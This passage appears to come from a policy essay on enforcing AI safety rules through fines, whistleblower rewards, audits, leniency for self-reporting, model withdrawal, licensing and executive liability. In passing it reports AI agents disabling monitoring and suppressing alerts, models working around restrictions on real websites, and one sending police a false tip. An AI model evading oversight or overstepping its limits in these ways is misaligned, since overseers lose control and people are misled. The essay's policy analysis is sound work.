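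But developers can report only what they notice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A reporting rule would therefore work better if it also set a minimum standard for monitoring and for keeping logs that the agents can't alter.

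**Whistleblowers.** Employees can report violations that leave no trace outside the company. Suppose 20 people know that the example developer skipped a test, and each has a 3% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 46%. Doubling each person's chance to 6% raises the overall chance to 71%. In reality, colleagues influence one another, and many own shares that would lose value if the company paid a large fine, so the true figures could be much lower.

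JD Supra's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls SB 53's whistleblower protections "robust", but the main ones cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who saw the missing test results might have to rely on more general laws.

Rewards could offset what employees stand to lose by reporting their employer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The same percentages would yield at least $200 million from a $2 billion fine, but at most $300,000 from the $1 million maximum fine under SB 53, which is too little to make up for losing a career at a leading AI company. If rewards are a share of the fine, larger fines can therefore also make detection more likely.

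**Audits.** An outside auditor can look for violations that nobody has reported. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check against. Because the commitments are voluntary, a bad audit report won't automatically lead to a fine.

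Developers that choose and pay their own auditors can choose lenient ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy at factories in Gujarat, India. Where factories hired their own auditors, the auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others check a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Measuring pollution is simpler than judging a safety test, but it would be easy to change who picks and pays AI auditors in the same way.

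Repeated audits make a negligent developer more likely to be caught. If each yearly audit had an independent 25% chance of finding a past violation, five audits would together have a 76% chance of finding it. The real gain would be smaller, since an auditor that misses a hidden file once will probably miss it again, and the developer may delete the evidence.

### Why would a developer report itself?

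In October, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

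One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Within five weeks of the disclosure, the four groups suing the AI companies had cited the false tip in their complaint. Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure about the disabled monitoring. Because disclosures can be used in lawsuits this way, a lawyer might reasonably advise another company to publish less.

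Larger fines give a negligent developer more reason to keep quiet. Suppose a developer that confesses is certain to pay the full fine, while one that keeps quiet has a 25% chance of paying it. Keeping quiet then saves an average of $750,000 if the fine is $1 million, and $1.5 billion if it is $2 billion. Legislators could add a penalty for concealment, but at the same chance of detection it would have to exceed three times the original fine, or $6 billion in the second case, to make confessing cheaper.

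Leniency for offenders who confess costs less. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that the state can fine them slightly less than they would pay on average by keeping quiet. This gives offenders a reason to confess, deters just as well, and saves investigators the effort of finding them. With a $4 billion fine, the example developer would pay $1 billion on average if it kept quiet, so the state could charge it, say, $750 million for confessing. That is still more than the $500 million it gained, so it can't profit by skipping care and then confessing.

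The reduced fine has to be more than the developer's gain but less than the fine it would pay on average if it stayed silent. If the full fine were $2 billion, both amounts would be $500 million, and no reduced fine could fall between them. A state that wants to offer leniency therefore has to set the full fine above the minimum needed for deterrence. Complete immunity would be a mistake for deliberate violations, because the developer would keep everything it gained.

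Honest mistakes are different, because a developer that didn't choose to break a rule wasn't expecting a gain that a penalty could take away. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, but not for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. A similar rule would have suited many of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, provided the companies had kept adequate logs and hadn't ignored earlier warnings.

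A discount on the state's fine doesn't protect a developer from private lawsuits, which may worry it more when the maximum fine is $1 million. American antitrust law deals with this by letting a cartel member that confesses and cooperates pay victims their actual losses instead of three times as much. AI legislators could similarly spare a developer that reports promptly from punitive damages while leaving it liable for compensation. But cartel leniency also works because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that skipped a test alone has no accomplices to fear except its own staff, so leniency depends on strong protection for whistleblowers.

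### Stopping a model

Courts and regulators can also order a developer to stop testing, delay a release or withdraw a model. Such orders can prevent harm directly, and they affect companies that have little cash. A rival with $1 billion could obey an order to switch off its model even if it couldn't pay a $2 billion fine.

Orders to delay or withdraw a model can also be very expensive. Suppose the example developer's newest model earns $10 million a day in profit. The table shows how long a delay or withdrawal would have to last to cost the developer as much as each fine.

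| Fine | Equivalent delay or withdrawal |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 2.4 hours |
| $100 million (10% of training cost) | 10 days |
| $600 million (3% of turnover) | 60 days |
| $2 billion | 200 days |

Suspending a product can cost a company far more than a fine, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. Regulators grounded the aircraft in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people, and US airlines couldn't fly it for about 20 months. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, and a year later it agreed to pay a criminal fine of $243.6 million.

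The effect of an order to hold back or withdraw a model depends heavily on when the regulator finds out about the negligence. The example developer skips care partly to release sooner. If the regulator found out before the release and held the model back until the developer had run the tests, the developer would lose that advantage, and the regulator wouldn't need to fine it four times the gain. If the regulator found out two years later, customers might already have moved to a newer model, and the developer would lose little by withdrawing the old one. Withdrawal would also achieve little if the developer had published the weights.

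An order to withdraw a useful model hurts its users as well as the company, whereas a fine moves money from the company to the state. If users gained $2 billion a year from the model, as in the earlier example, a 200-day withdrawal would cost them about $1.1 billion. This is a good reason to use withdrawal to remove a danger and fines to punish past conduct. An order to stop one risky kind of test would cause smaller losses for everyone. It would have been enough to deal with the July attack, since the agents were running experimental models that OpenAI hadn't released.

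### Deleting a model

The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models they built from improperly obtained data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had trained on its users' photos.

An order to delete a model, like a fine based on training cost, deters less as training gets cheaper. At the rate used earlier, the example developer could replace its model after two years for about $50 million, though it would still lose customers in the meantime. The order would also have to cover copies and any models distilled from the original, because otherwise the developer could delete the weights and keep most of the model's abilities.

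### Permission to operate

A regulator has much more power over a company that needs its permission, as the case of driverless cars shows. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of traffic violations, and Waymo also took them off freeways in its other markets. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, contrasts this with the lawsuit against OpenAI. Waymo wants to expand to London and Japan, and a poor safety reputation could prevent it from getting permission there. Lansing also notes that AI models are harder to regulate across borders than cars.

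Waymo's restriction took effect at once, while Bonta has to persuade a judge before OpenAI must change anything. No American law requires a developer to get a licence before it trains or tests a frontier model. A licensing requirement would let a regulator restrict AI developers without first going to court. It would also reduce the need for detection, since a developer would have to show, before releasing a model, that it had done the tests. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge the evidence, and a developer could still falsify it.

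According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic has been lobbying for a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model's release if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would examine developers and their models periodically. Anthropic told Politico that the bill represents proposals it has advocated since June.

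Tom's Hardware questioned whether this would be enough to stop a model from going out of control, and said the department would effectively be the only agency able to halt one. The developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluator's independence, but the Gujarat factories' auditors often failed to meet that condition. A power over releases also wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. And if a single federal agency were slow or politically reluctant to act, as it could be, it would matter a great deal whether states like California could still go to court.

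Developers also have reason to fear that evaluators will block safe models. In the example, a careful developer would lose an average of $60 million per release if evaluators wrongly blocked one safe model in ten for 60 days. That loss is substantial, but small compared with the $1 billion of expected harm that care prevents each year. A short deadline for the evaluators and a quick appeal would reduce the loss.

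### Making executives pay

The people who decide to skip a test rarely pay the company's fine themselves. Suppose an executive expects a $5 million bonus for releasing a model early. With a 25% chance of being caught, a personal fine would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh the bonus. That is a hundredth of the fine needed to deter the company, and many senior executives at AI companies could afford it. The law would also have to stop the company from reimbursing executives or buying insurance that covers the fine.

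Personal liability, like corporate liability, can be limited by what the defendant is able to pay. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion for failing to protect the Fukushima plant, far more than any of them could pay. A higher court overturned the order in 2025. A smaller penalty that executives could pay, imposed before any accident for ignoring a specific warning, would probably influence them more than a ruinous one after a catastrophe.

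Prison and bans from the industry don't depend on the offender's wealth. American law already allows criminal charges against managers who were in a position to prevent certain violations, even if they didn't take part. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, though he was fined only $250. Prosecutors seldom bring such charges in large companies, where many people share a decision and each can say that someone else was responsible. PG&E pleaded guilty over the Camp Fire, but none of its executives went to prison for it.

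Legislators could make responsibility easier to prove by requiring a named executive to certify that the developer has followed its safety framework. American chief executives already sign their companies' financial reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A similar signature on each frontier model's safety report would give an executive a personal reason to ask whether the staff had run the tests. It would also make some executives insist on unnecessary delays or demand higher pay for the risk.
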